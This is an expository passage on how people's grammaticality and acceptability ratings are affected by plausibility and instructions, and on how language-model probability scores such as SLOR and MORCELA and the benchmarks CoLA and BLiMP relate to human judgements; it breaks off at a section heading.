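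Langsford and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the reversal in Juzek and Häussler's 2019 ratings, where contradictions were rated more grammatical than agreement errors but less meaningful. Juzek and Häussler compared grammar with sense, whereas Langsford and colleagues compared grammar with overall acceptability. Acceptability already includes grammar, so its ratings are bound to follow grammaticality ratings more closely than ratings of sense do. The 2019 ratings cover eight sentence types, about the minimum for a state-trace analysis. With such large reversals, the analysis would probably rule out a single quality behind both sets of ratings.

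### Caution and noise

How could one quality produce shifts in opposite directions? Langsford and colleagues answer with a model that Markus Bader and Jana Häussler had based on signal detection theory. Each sentence has a fixed quality, but a person's impression of it varies from one occasion to the next. The person accepts the sentence if the impression exceeds a threshold. For a yes/no question,

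P(yes) = Φ((q − t) ÷ s)

where q is the sentence's quality, t the threshold, s the amount of random variation (the noise), and Φ converts the result into a proportion using a bell curve.

Suppose an agreement error has a quality of 0.2 and an ordinary sentence a quality of 2. With a threshold of 0 and noise of 1, people accept the error 58% of the time and the ordinary sentence 98% of the time. Suppose they then become more careful, which raises the threshold to 0.5 and lowers the noise to 0.5 but leaves the quality of both sentences unchanged. They now accept the error 27% of the time and the ordinary sentence 99.9% of the time.

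A six-point scale has five thresholds between answers, and each can move by a different amount. Ratings of the centre-embedded sentences could therefore rise because people became more reluctant to use the lowest answers. Langsford and colleagues suggest that the question about grammar made people more cautious and their answers less noisy. People also took slightly longer to answer that question, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is consistent with thinking harder.

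The model shows that opposite shifts don't prove there are two qualities, but it doesn't show that there is only one. Because so many thresholds are free to move, the model can fit almost any set of shifts that keeps the sentence types in the same order, and the state-trace analysis had already tested that order. Langsford and colleagues don't report trying to estimate the thresholds or the noise from their ratings.

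Extra care could also make judgements less reliable as evidence of grammar. Gross, in *Linguistic Judgments As Evidence*, points out that a quick, unreflective judgement is more likely to reflect a speaker's grammar than the speaker's beliefs about language. And since grammaticality has to be inferred, participants who answer a question about grammar have to form a small theory. Their theory will usually be right for an agreement error, but they have little to base one on when a sentence breaks no rule taught at school.

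### What the experiment leaves open about plausibility

The instructions mentioned green ideas, and the quiz made people agree that a grammatical sentence need not make sense, but none of the fifteen sentence types varied how sensible the content was. They were grammatical illusions, hard sentences and disputed examples from a journal. A comparative illusion has no coherent meaning, but it is an illusion because people fail to notice that. The experiment therefore can't show whether people penalise nonsense any less when they are told to judge structure.

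To measure that, an experimenter would need sensible and nonsensical versions of the same sentences, and two groups with different instructions. The effect of the instruction is

(sensible − nonsense, ordinary instructions) − (sensible − nonsense, structure only)

The instruction's effect is the plausibility penalty without it minus the penalty with it. A difference of zero means the instruction does not reduce the penalty, and a difference equal to the penalty without the instruction means it removes the penalty. Juzek and Häussler measured the penalty only with the instruction.

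It would be useful to measure the first as well, because the wording in ordinary rating experiments often leaves the matter open. In *Subject islands do not reduce to construction-specific discourse function* (2025), 72 people rated English sentences on a six-point scale. The researchers defined a fully acceptable sentence as natural, "grammatical" English that one might imagine a friend or colleague using, and a fully unacceptable one as containing a clear error that no English speaker would make. "My sister Jane is married to a bachelor" fits neither definition, since it's hard to imagine a friend saying it, but it contains no such error. Participants would have to decide for themselves how to rate it, and their decisions would presumably differ.

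Clearer instructions can at least reduce that kind of disagreement. Schütze cites Bley-Vroman, Felix and Ioup (1988), who got very inconsistent answers in pilot studies with minimal instructions. In the main experiment, with fuller instructions and examples, agreement reached 90%. But people can agree and still all mark a sentence down because it is absurd.

### Asking people for their reasons

Another approach is to keep the rating task unchanged and find out afterwards what the ratings meant. In "Acceptability ratings cannot be taken at face value", a chapter in the 2020 collection *Linguistic Intuitions*, Schütze used structured interviews to investigate examples from *Linguistic Inquiry* on which ordinary people's ratings appeared to conflict with the linguists' analysis. The examples came from a study by Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida. Gross reports that 95% of the journal judgements sampled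 in that study replicated.

A conflict of this kind doesn't always mean that a judgement failed to replicate, because linguists usually claim only that one sentence is better than another. For example, linguists treated "We proved Susan to the authorities to be the thief" as good and the public rated it low, but it could still be better than the ungrammatical sentence it was meant to contrast with.

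According to Langsford and colleagues' summary of the interviews, Schütze found that for at least some of the disputed examples, the ratings and the linguists' analysis reflected different properties of the sentence. In such cases the public's rating doesn't refute the analysis, because the person may have understood the sentence in a way the linguist didn't intend or had trouble with an unknown word. Schütze therefore wants researchers to collect people's reasons along with their scores.

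Earlier studies that recorded people's reasons found that some rejected sentences for reasons other than grammar, which the rejections alone would not have revealed. The linguist Guy Carden interviewed people and found that one rejected every command because he would have added "please". In 1961, Archibald Hill tested ten people, including three linguists and several professors of English. According to Schütze, Hill asked them only to accept grammatical sentences and reject ungrammatical ones. Two of those who rejected "I never heard a green horse smoke a dozen oranges" changed their minds when somebody pointed out that it was true. Another participant rejected a sentence because it didn't begin with a capital letter.

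The green horse example is also a rare recorded case in which people clearly judged a sentence's grammar by its content. But it involves only two people, and they may have been deferring to the person who corrected them.

Schoenmakers warns that people usually don't know why they judge a sentence as they do and are likely to invent a justification when asked. This applies most strongly to explanations of why a sentence sounded bad. A participant's account of what the sentence meant, or of which word was unfamiliar, is easier to trust and to check, for example by asking for a paraphrase. The misunderstandings that Schütze wanted to catch mostly concern meaning or unfamiliar words.

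Asking for reasons can also change the judgement. In a 1979 study by Bialystok, people who answered yes or no leaned towards accepting sentences, while people who had to identify specific errors leaned towards finding one. An experimenter could avoid this by collecting all the ratings before asking for reasons, although by then people may have forgotten what they were thinking.

Even a few raters' reasons would help explain the penalty for contradictions. The penalty might come from a minority who rated the grammar of "My sister Jane is married to a bachelor" 1 or 2. Any of them who told an interviewer that a bachelor can't be married would have misunderstood the task or failed to follow it, and clearer instructions or more practice might help them. But if nearly everyone took off a point and couldn't say why, better instructions probably wouldn't remove the penalty.

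## Predicting human ratings from language-model probabilities

Computational linguists test how closely a language model's scores for hundreds or thousands of varied sentences match the average human rating of each sentence.

Such a test needs bad sentences as well as good ones, and collections of published text contain few bad ones. For *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) produced bad sentences by taking 600 sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and using Google Translate to translate them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. One sentence about hunting ended "their firepower was deadly". This became "their firepower fatal" after translation through Norwegian and "firepower they were fatal" after translation through Japanese. The final set had 500 originals and 500 translated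 sentences for each of the four languages.

Mechanical Turk workers rated how natural the sentences were, using a yes/no choice, a four-point scale or a slider. The choice of scale hardly mattered, since the average ratings from any two correlated at 0.92 or more. On the four-point scale, the hunting sentence scored 3.69 in the original and 1.18 after being translated into Japanese and back.

Translation can damage the sense of a sentence as well as its grammar, as Lau and colleagues acknowledged, so the ratings may reflect both.

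### From probability to SLOR

A language model's probability for a sentence is the chance that a randomly chosen sentence will be exactly that one, which is tiny even for good sentences. The hunting sentence occurs once among the corpus's nearly five million sentences, and nobody would expect to find it in another corpus of that size. We can't define grammatical sentences as those with a probability above some cut-off, because the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1. At most 100 sentences can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and any other cut-off above zero also allows only a finite number.

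A sentence's probability also falls with each added word, and falls more if the word is rare. "I saw a yak" is as acceptable as "I saw a cat" but much less probable. Length was only weakly related to people's ratings, at least for sentences of 8 to 25 words, where its correlation with the four-point ratings was −0.13.

Lau and colleagues tried several corrections. The most reliable one for whole sentences was SLOR, which Pauls and Klein had proposed for a different task:

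SLOR(s) = (log p_model(s) − log p_unigram(s)) ÷ |s|

Here |s| is the number of words, and p_unigram is the product of the words' frequencies. SLOR is therefore the model's average improvement per word over guessing from word frequency alone. The figures below are invented and use base-10 logarithms.

| String | log p_model | log p_unigram | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I saw a cat | −8.0 | −12 | 1.0 |
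| I saw a yak | −11.0 | −15 | 1.0 |
| Cat a saw I | −10.4 | −12 | 0.4 |

The jumble has a higher raw log-probability than the sentence about the yak. SLOR scores the two good sentences equally and the jumble lower.

SLOR does not correct for plausibility. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so the corrections for frequency and length are identical. If a model assigns the first sentence 100 times the probability of the second, its SLOR is higher by 0.4 (the base-10 logarithm of 100, divided by five words), although the grammar is the same.

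### How closely the scores matched the ratings

The models learned from about 100 million words of ordinary text, without any ratings. Some were n-gram models, which predict each word from the one, two or three words before it. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a compressed record of everything earlier in the sentence, did best on the translated sentences. The table gives the network's correlations with people's average ratings. The last column shows how well one randomly chosen person's rating matched the average of the others, which is a fairer target than a perfect correlation of 1.

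| Sentences | Raw log-probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Textbook examples, odd meanings removed | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

The examples in the last row come from David Adger's syntax textbook *Core Syntax*. SLOR made the network's results worse on these examples, and simple n-gram models did better, reaching about 0.5 when Lau and colleagues scored each sentence by its least expected word. They suggest this is because textbook examples are short and usually go wrong at a single word.

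These results are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, Lau, Armendariz and colleagues, in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, reached 0.70 on new translated sentences with BERT, close to the 0.75 for one person. Their best score for BERT, called PenLP, corrects for length but ignores word frequency:

PenLP(s) = log P(s) ÷ ((5 + |s|) ÷ 6)^0.8

BERT sees the words on both sides of the one it is predicting, so its P(s) is a measure of confidence and not a true probability. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* describes a 2026 experiment by Jang and colleagues in which log-probabilities gave correlations of 0.72 to 0.79. Asking some models directly for a rating worked better, with 0.89 for GPT-4o. These are rank correlations on different sentences, so they only roughly measure progress since 2020.

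### Is grammar itself a matter of probability?

Besides seeking accurate predictions, Lau, Clark and Lappin proposed that the grammar itself might assign probabilities to both well-formed and ill-formed strings. Many linguists assume instead that a grammar divides strings into sentences and non-sentences, and that something else, such as limited memory, makes the ratings graded.

Lau and colleagues began by showing how graded the ratings were. With a slider, people often chose middle positions for sentences, as they did when judging how fat or thin a pictured body was. They seldom chose the middle when judging whether a number was odd or even. Lau and colleagues accept that graded ratings could come from a yes/no grammar. But they argue that probabilistic models predict the ratings of thousands of sentences, while nobody has combined a yes/no grammar with a theory of processing precise enough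 to do the same.

That supports a probabilistic *grammar* only if the models succeed by predicting the grammatical part of the ratings. Lau and colleagues say that neither their models nor people's judgements separate syntax from meaning, so plausibility could account for some of the gradience.

The filtered textbook examples were meant to deal with this objection. Five linguistically trained people marked sentences with odd meanings, and Lau and colleagues removed these, along with very short sentences and doubtful cases, leaving 133. The ratings were still graded. For good sentences they were more spread out than in an unfiltered sample, with an entropy (a measure of spread, here at most 2) of 1.41 against 1.17. Odd meanings therefore can't be the only source of gradience. The filter was imperfect, though, because the five agreed poorly about which sentences were odd, with a kappa of 0.30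 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

### Three measures of the same model

In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) doubted that a correlation was enough to make these models rivals to existing theories of syntax. They retrained the recurrent network and a trigram model, which looks back two words, and scored sentences with SLOR. They tested the models on sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry* and Adger's textbook, and on all 120 orderings of the five words in Chomsky's sentence about green ideas.

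The researchers averaged over eight wordings of each sentence type for the journal and textbook examples. For Chomsky's sentence, they showed people 7,140 pairs of strings with its words in different orders and asked which string in each pair was better. A rating system from chess converted these choices into scores. People preferred three orders to Chomsky's own, including "Green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

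Sprouse and colleagues then measured success in three ways:

- *Correlation with ratings* is the measure that Lau and colleagues had used.
- *Good or bad category* replaces each SLOR with one of two labels, using whichever cut-off suits the model best, and correlates the labels with the ratings.
- *Predicted contrast* takes two sentence types that differ in one grammatical property and checks whether the model scores the good one higher.

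The table shows the results for the recurrent network and, for comparison, how well the linguists' published marks, such as asterisks, correlated with the ratings.

| Test set | Correlation with ratings | Category, network | Category, linguists' marks | Contrasts the network got backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 24% |
| Textbook | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 12% |
| Chomsky's words | 0.44 | – | – | 12% |

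A model can do fairly well on correlation and badly on contrasts because ratings in a varied set differ for many reasons, and capturing any of them raises the correlation. An extreme example is a model that gives 1 to sensible sentences and 0 to nonsense, and can't detect agreement errors at all. In Juzek and Häussler's 2019 data, its scores would have a correlation of 0.19 with the average grammar ratings of the four versions in the contradiction set, and 0.39 in the set with "for" clashes. But it would score "is married to a lawyer" and "are married to a lawyer" the same, so it would fail every agreement contrast.

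The actual network's category results were about as good as its correlations, so it didn't show such a split. It got most contrasts right, though guessing would have got half right. The "cost" that Sprouse and colleagues attribute to these models is mainly the gap between the network and the linguists' marks.

Lappin and Lau's reply, *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, objects to that comparison. The marks are judgements by linguists, so correlating them with other people's ratings shows how well two groups of people agree. It doesn't test a grammar, because nobody has built a yes/no grammar that could label all these sentences, and treating the marks as the output of such a grammar assumes what is in dispute. Sprouse and colleagues had admitted that using the marks was "a bit circular" for the journal examples, but thought it fairer for the textbook, which sets out a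 single consistent theory.

Lappin and Lau would treat the marks as an upper limit on what any model could achieve. They divide the network's category results by that limit and get 0.56 for the journal and 0.58 for the textbook. For the journal they used a limit of 0.71, but Sprouse and colleagues had reported 0.78, and dividing by that gives 0.51. Lappin and Lau also point out that the network had learned from ordinary text but was tested on linguists' invented examples, and that training on Wikipedia had generally worked better than training on the British National Corpus.

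Their objection to the category comparison is convincing, but it doesn't account for the network's errors on the contrasts. Sprouse and colleagues counted only journal and textbook contrasts that people's ratings had confirmed, and the network got 24% of the journal ones backwards. That is a failure even if grammaticality isn't a yes/no matter. Langsford and colleagues add that the measures could differ even if all the judgements reflected a single quality.

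Chomsky's words also show how an odd meaning can make grammatical differences harder for a model to detect. The trigram model got 35% of those contrasts wrong, nearly three times as many as the network. Sprouse and colleagues attribute its weaker results to the absurd meanings, because such word combinations hardly ever occur in the corpus. When a combination is missing, the model falls back on shorter ones and finally on the frequency of single words. SLOR subtracts word frequency, so little remains to tell one order from another. Even so, in Chomsky's original pair, the trigram probability of "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is about 38 times that of the reversed string.

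### Too much correction for frequency and length

SLOR applies the same correction to every model. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested whether it is the right amount, using two families of transformer models, Pythia and OPT, and 1,450 sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*. Their score, MORCELA, has two adjustable numbers, β and γ:

MORCELA(s) = (log p_model(s) − β log p_unigram(s) + γ) ÷ |s|

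Setting β to 1 and γ to 0 gives SLOR. Tjuatja and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the human ratings and checked the results on sentences not used in the fitting. The best β was below 1 for every model, and generally smaller for larger models. The best γ was always positive, so dividing by length alone favours long sentences too much.

Large models need less correction for frequency because they predict rare words better from context. After "The Tibetan herders milked the", a good model may well give "yak" a high probability, so the word hardly lowers the sentence's probability. Correcting for the word's full rarity then raises the sentence's score too much.

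For the two largest Pythia models, MORCELA's correlation with the ratings was up to 0.33 higher than that of raw log-probability and 0.17 higher than SLOR's. Tjuatja and colleagues also report that MORCELA closed 46% of the gap between SLOR's correlation and 0.86, the correlation between the average ratings of two halves of the raters. These figures imply correlations of about 0.33 for raw log-probability, 0.49 for SLOR and 0.66 for MORCELA. A low correlation for SLOR may therefore be partly due to SLOR's correction, and may not show how much the model knows about grammar.

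### Does plausibility raise the correlation?

If a language model assigns low probability to sentences with odd content, part of its correlation with human ratings may come from that content rather than from grammar. Langsford and colleagues warn that testing models on ratings that mix different factors could favour models that rely on one factor and ignore another. They compare this with image-recognition networks, which have relied more on texture than shape because texture was easier to learn and predicted the right label well.

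To find out whether this happens, researchers could ask a separate group to rate how plausible the sentences are and calculate a partial correlation, which removes whatever the model's scores and the acceptability ratings both share with plausibility:

r(m,a | p) = (r_ma − r_mp × r_ap) ÷ √((1 − r_mp²)(1 − r_ap²))

Suppose a model's scores correlate at 0.6 with acceptability ratings and 0.5 with plausibility ratings, and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6. The partial correlation between the model's scores and acceptability, controlling for plausibility, is then 0.43, so a good part of the original 0.6 would have depended on plausibility.

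The formula could remove too much for badly translated sentences. Häussler and Juzek found in 2021 that people give ungrammatical sentences lower ratings for meaning, so some of what the formula removes would be grammar. A better test would vary grammar and plausibility independently, as their 2019 experiment did, and compare how much the model's score drops for nonsense and for an agreement error. If the model's scores followed the ratings among the grammatical sentences alone, where only the content varied, that success could not come from detecting errors.

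None of the modelling studies above ran either test. The closest evidence comes from the filtered textbook examples, where the network's SLOR scores correlated with ratings at 0.23. Sprouse and colleagues got 0.55 on textbook examples without that filter. If plausibility had been helping the model, filtering should lower the correlation. But the two studies used different sentences and raters, and Sprouse and colleagues averaged over eight wordings, which evens out chance variation and tends to raise correlations. Lau and colleagues say that filtering didn't change the general level of their models' performance, but they don't report model scores for the unfiltered textbook sample, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

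They also tried a model that keeps track of a text's topic, so that it might detect incoherent sentences. With SLOR, it reached 0.33 on the British National Corpus sentences, compared with 0.45 for a similar model without topics. The two were nearly equal on English Wikipedia. Topics are a poor substitute for plausibility, however, because "The man bit the dog" is on the same topic as "The dog bit the man".

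*Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) provides more direct evidence that meaning affects the ratings. It used sentences from essays by non-native speakers of English, and a measure of semantic coherence that took account of word order correlated with acceptability at 0.49. In the 2020 version of the paper, misspellings, word order and word similarity together did almost as well as neural language models (0.494 against 0.527). This suggests that a score can match ratings quite well while using little information about syntax. But a learner who picks the wrong word or puts it in the wrong place may damage both grammar and meaning, so the 0.49 is not an estimate of the effect of plausibility.

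There is some reason to think plausibility isn't the main source of the models' success. Tjuatja and colleagues kept only pairs of a good and a bad sentence that earlier researchers had found equally plausible, so plausibility can't help distinguish the two sentences in a pair. The best correlations were still about 0.66. Plausibility could help predict differences between pairs if some pairs described stranger situations than others. Comparing only the differences within each pair would rule that out.

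Frequency could also explain a match between ratings and probabilities. Poliak, Chen and Gibson (2025), in *Word and construction probabilities explain the acceptability of certain long-distance dependency structures*, discuss questions such as "What did Mary whine that John bought?" Whining that somebody bought something is plausible, but "whine that" is an unusual combination. If that is why the question sounds odd, a model that tracks how often people use a construction will predict the low rating from frequency alone.

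For the translated sentences, plain errors are probably the main reason model probabilities correlate with human ratings. The originals came from published text, so most described sensible situations before translation introduced the errors. Plausibility may well contribute too, but the published correlations don't show how much.

### Ratings with text or pictures

In their 2020 study, Lau and colleagues also tested how surrounding text affects ratings. They translated 50 Wikipedia sentences into each of four languages and back, which gave 250 sentences including the originals. One group rated each sentence by itself. A second group first read the three sentences that came before it in the article, and a third read three sentences from an unrelated article. To make sure the second and third groups had read the context, the study had them identify its topic before rating the sentence. All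 three groups answered the same question about naturalness, which didn't ask them to consider the context.

Context pushed the ratings towards the middle of the four-point scale. Good sentences lost 0.08 points on average and bad ones gained 0.45. This happened even when the context was unrelated to the sentence, so Lau and colleagues think the extra reading left people with less attention for the sentence. An average can reach the end of the scale only if everyone agrees, so a few careless answers move it inwards. Extreme averages also tend to be less extreme when measured again, but *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* cites a later analysis that ruled this out as the explanation.

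Relevant text also raised ratings compared with unrelated text, by about the same amount for good and bad sentences. The grammar hadn't changed, so people were apparently giving sentences credit for fitting what came before, much as the French speakers marked down a sentence about tackling a toad. This hardly affected the order of the sentences, and ratings with relevant text correlated at 0.94 with ratings without any preceding text. Moving all ratings proportionally towards the middle doesn't change a correlation either, but it shrinks the contrasts between sentence types.

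Most of the models also predicted ratings better when given relevant text, even if the people who gave the ratings had not seen it. The correlation for one recurrent network rose from 0.53 to 0.63. Perhaps the text made names and topic words less surprising, so that more of the remaining improbability came from errors. Unrelated text made the predictions worse.

In the 2026 experiment, Jang and colleagues used pictures instead of text. They took sentences from online material that had appeared after the models' training, damaged some by machine translation, and had GPT-5 generate a matching picture for each. People rated the sentences with the matching picture, with an unrelated one or with none. With a picture, people's ratings hardly moved towards the middle, but the models' ratings did. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can disregard a picture more easily than a text they have just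 read, whereas the models process the picture as part of the sentence's context.

Pictures could also test whether plausibility affects ratings. "The man used a blow-dryer to dry the thin spaghetti" describes something odd but possible. If people's ratings of it rose after they saw a picture of the scene, and rose more than their ratings of a sentence about a strainer shown with its own picture, the difference could not be due to grammar.

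## CoLA and BLiMP, two benchmarks built on judgements

Averaged ratings are expensive to collect, so many tests of language models use ready-made answers instead. Two of the best known are CoLA, the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, which labels single sentences good or bad, and BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, in which a model has to favour the better of two sentences. In both, linguists decided the right answers and other speakers checked only a small sample. Plausibility can affect a CoLA label directly, but in BLiMP it should mostly cancel out, because the two sentences in a pair are supposed to be equally plausible.

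### Whose judgement a CoLA label records

Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, collected 10,657 English sentences from 23 linguistics publications, including syntax textbooks, a reference book on verbs and an influential dissertation from 1967. About 70% of the sentences are labelled acceptable. The labels come from the publications, whose authors relied on their own judgement or that of a few native speakers. The authors had usually invented the sentences themselves to support an argument.

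Published examples have an advantage as test items. An unacceptable one usually has a single identifiable fault and closely resembles an acceptable sentence, because its author wanted to illustrate one point.

Some labels are attached to sentences that the original author never judged, because Warstadt and colleagues edited some examples by hand, though they tried to preserve the author's point. They replaced words that were not among the 100,000 most frequent in the British National Corpus, so "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily". They also completed fragments, turning "The Bill's book" into "The Bill's book has a red cover".

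Fewer than 3% of the examples were marked as doubtful. Warstadt and colleagues left out those marked "?" or "#" and counted those marked "??" or "*?" as bad. Many linguists use "#" for odd meaning, so leaving out the "#" examples removed sentences explicitly marked as odd in meaning. Any that a linguist had marked with an asterisk for the same reason stayed in.

### Bad labels that rest on meaning

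The makers of CoLA also sorted the bad examples by what was wrong with them.

| Defect | Example | In CoLA? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word form | Maryann should leaving | yes |
| Wrong structure | What did Bill buy potatoes and? | yes |
| Wrong meaning | Kim persuaded it to rain | yes |
| Odd situation | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour | no |
| Intended meaning unavailable | He loves John (meaning that John loves himself) | no |
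| Broken schoolbook rule | Prepositions are good to end sentences with | no |
| Impossible new word | This train is arrivable | no |

Warstadt and colleagues removed a sentence as a "pragmatic anomaly" if people could interpret it and only knowledge of the world showed that the situation was odd. They kept sentences in which a verb that requires a living subject or object lacks one. CoLA therefore treats a broken selectional restriction as a valid reason to label a sentence unacceptable. This is a convention, as linguists still dispute the question.

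The boundary is hard to apply. A follow-up study, *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2019), annotated the 1,043 sentences of CoLA's development set, which researchers use to check a model while they are still working on it. One of the bad sentences is "John is tall on several occasions". CoLA includes this sentence but excludes the one about Bill, although both combine a description with an unsuitable time phrase, like the sentence about the removers who were dropping a safe for ten minutes. A person's height doesn't normally come and go, but a reader can imagine a story in which it does, just as a reader can imagine a ladder so high that Bill takes an hour to fall off it.

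The annotation gives a rough idea of how common such labels are. One of the two researchers marked 31 sentences for a semantic violation, 62 for an error in inflection or agreement, and 65 for an extra or missing word. If the development set has the same share of bad sentences as the whole corpus, about 310 of its sentences are bad, and at most a tenth of those contain a semantic violation.

Not all semantic violations describe odd situations, as these bad sentences from CoLA show.

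| Sentence | What makes it bad | Is the situation odd? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim persuaded it to rain | nobody can persuade the weather | yes |
| John is tall on several occasions | being tall is normally lasting | yes |
| It tries to leave the country | "it" has to refer to something that can try | only if "it" refers to nothing |
| Many information was provided | "information" has no plural | no |
| Usually, any lion is majestic | "any" doesn't combine with "usually" in this way | no |

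The sentence about leaving the country is bad only if "it" is the empty "it" of "it is raining". If "it" refers to a dog or a company, the sentence is fine. A textbook can explain which reading is intended, but CoLA contains only the sentence and its label. A model that labels the sentence acceptable is therefore marked wrong, though most readers would presumably accept it too.

### How far new raters agreed with CoLA

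Warstadt and colleagues had five PhD students in linguistics, all native speakers of English, judge 200 sentences. The students agreed with 86.1% of the labels on average. Their majority verdict matched 87%, although the separate results in the paper's table imply 89%.

Many of the students' disagreements with CoLA must have been shared, because the students agreed with their own majority 93% of the time, more often than with CoLA. If the disagreements had been independent slips, the majority of five would have matched about 98% of the labels, since a majority vote normally removes a lot of individual error. Warstadt and colleagues attribute one or two percentage points of the disagreement to errors in reading the scanned publications, and the rest to missing context or differences in dialect.

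They don't report whether agreement was worse for sentences with a semantic violation. The students' answers are public, but checking them wouldn't help much. About 3% of the development set has such a violation, so a sample of 200 would contain only about six.

Because most CoLA sentences are labelled acceptable, a model could reach about 70% accuracy by accepting every sentence. Researchers therefore report the Matthews correlation, which compares two sets of yes/no answers and is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The students averaged 0.697. The best model of 2018 reached 0.341 on sentences from publications it had trained on and 0.281 on sentences from other publications. A year later, Warstadt and Bowman reported an average of 0.582 for BERT.

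All these models had first been trained on labelled sentences from CoLA, whose training set holds 8,551. A good result could therefore reflect what a model had already learned or what it learned from the labels. Warstadt and colleagues found that their classifiers gained much of the benefit of the full set from 300 labelled examples, which suggests that they mostly learned to apply what they had learned earlier. But a classifier can also learn from the labels the convention that "Kim persuaded it to rain" counts as bad.

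A high CoLA score thus shows that a model can reproduce linguists' published judgements after training on enough of them. Most of those judgements concern grammar, so the score isn't mainly a measure of plausibility. But it can't show that a model separates grammar from meaning, because the labels don't separate them. Once a model agrees with the labels more often than trained linguists do, further gains may come from learning particular authors' habits.

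### How BLiMP produces odd sentences

By the time Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) published *BLiMP*, the models BERT and T5 were approaching or exceeding individual people's agreement with CoLA's labels. BLiMP needs no labelled training data. It consists of pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one unacceptable, and a model gets credit for a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence.

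BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 12 areas of grammar. A linguist wrote a template for each set, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. In one set, each sentence describes someone doing something to "this" or "that" thing, and the noun is singular in the good version and plural in the bad one.

Each word in the vocabulary has notes on its grammar and meaning, which the program uses to give a verb a suitable subject and object. The notes don't cover what people usually do. "Sam ran around some glaciers" is allowed because people can run and glaciers can be run around. The good sentences in BLiMP also include "Anne's doctor cleans one important book and Stacey cleans a few" and "What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover?"

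To check the pairs, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people on Mechanical Turk judge five pairs from each set by forced choice. The majority preferred the intended sentence in 96.4% of the pairs, and 88.6% of individual answers matched the intended choice. A set stayed in the benchmark if the majority agreed with at least four of its five labels. They left out two other sets that failed this test. Both percentages come from 335 pairs, or one in every 200 in the benchmark.

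Voting raised agreement by almost eight points for BLiMP, compared with about one point for CoLA. BLiMP had more raters per item, and their mistakes also seem to have been more scattered, which makes them easier to correct by vote. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman note that choosing between two similar sentences may also be easier than judging one alone.

Individual agreement varied widely between sets. It was 99% for "The forgotten newspaper article was bad" against "The forgot newspaper article was bad", but only 61% for a set with questions such as "Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed?" A Romanian benchmark, *BLiMP-RO* (2026), reports 96% human accuracy and 93.1% agreement, but these figures cover only the 493 pairs that remained after validation, so one would expect them to be high.

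### How pairing cancels plausibility

Warstadt and colleagues argue that odd sentences do no harm, because both members of a pair will be equally implausible. To see why, suppose a sentence's score is the sum of a part that depends on its grammar (G) and a part that depends on its content (C). Then

score(good) − score(bad) = (G_good − G_bad) + (C_good − C_bad)

If both sentences describe the same event, the second bracket is zero, however strange the event is. Hu and colleagues later formalised this condition as a requirement that the two sentences share a message.

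One well-matched pair is "Phillip was lifting this mouse" and "Phillip was lifting this mice". Many language models calculate a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The first four words are the same in both sentences, so their contribution cancels exactly. Apart from the full stop, the result depends only on

log P("mouse" | "Phillip was lifting this") − log P("mice" | "Phillip was lifting this")

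Lifting a mouse is less usual than lifting a box, but that lowers the probability of "mouse" and "mice" alike. The figures below are invented base-10 log probabilities, and they assume that the oddity lowers each version's log probability by two.

| Object | Good sentence | Bad sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| this box / this boxes | −11 | −13 | 2 |
| this mouse / this mice | −13 | −15 | 2 |

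The difference in score is the same within each pair. But the good sentence about the mouse has the same score as the bad sentence about the boxes, so comparing those two would wrongly suggest that the model can't detect the error. The mouse pair isn't perfect, since "mouse" and "mice" may differ in frequency, but plausibility can't explain a preference for "mouse".

BLiMP pairs "Danielle visited Irene" with "The eye visited Irene". The bad sentence is meant to show that "visit" needs a living subject. But the two sentences describe different events, and only the first could happen, so a model with no grammar would still choose correctly if it had learned which things can visit people. The pair tests grammar only if selectional restrictions like this one belong to syntax.

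A model's wrong answer is also hard to interpret. Far more English sentences begin with "The" than with "Danielle", so a model could favour the bad sentence just because the name is rare. People chose the intended sentence in this set 87% of the time, and GPT-2, the strongest model in the original study, chose it 80% of the time. These numbers don't show how much of the seven-point gap comes from grammar, plausibility or names.

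Two of the 67 sets directly test the need for a living participant. At least 12 more swap one content word for another, as in "Aaron breaks the glass" and "Aaron appeared the glass", or "Julia wasn't fun to talk to" and "Julia wasn't unlikely to talk to". Most of the bad sentences in these pairs contain a structural error, but the swap also changes what the sentence is about, so the two sentences may not be equally plausible. The two groups of sets together make up about a fifth of the benchmark.

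Other pairs rely on world knowledge to a lesser extent. To prefer "Katherine can't help herself" to "Katherine can't help himself", a model must have learned that Katherine is usually a woman's name. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge relying on such stereotypes.

### The 2023 re-examination

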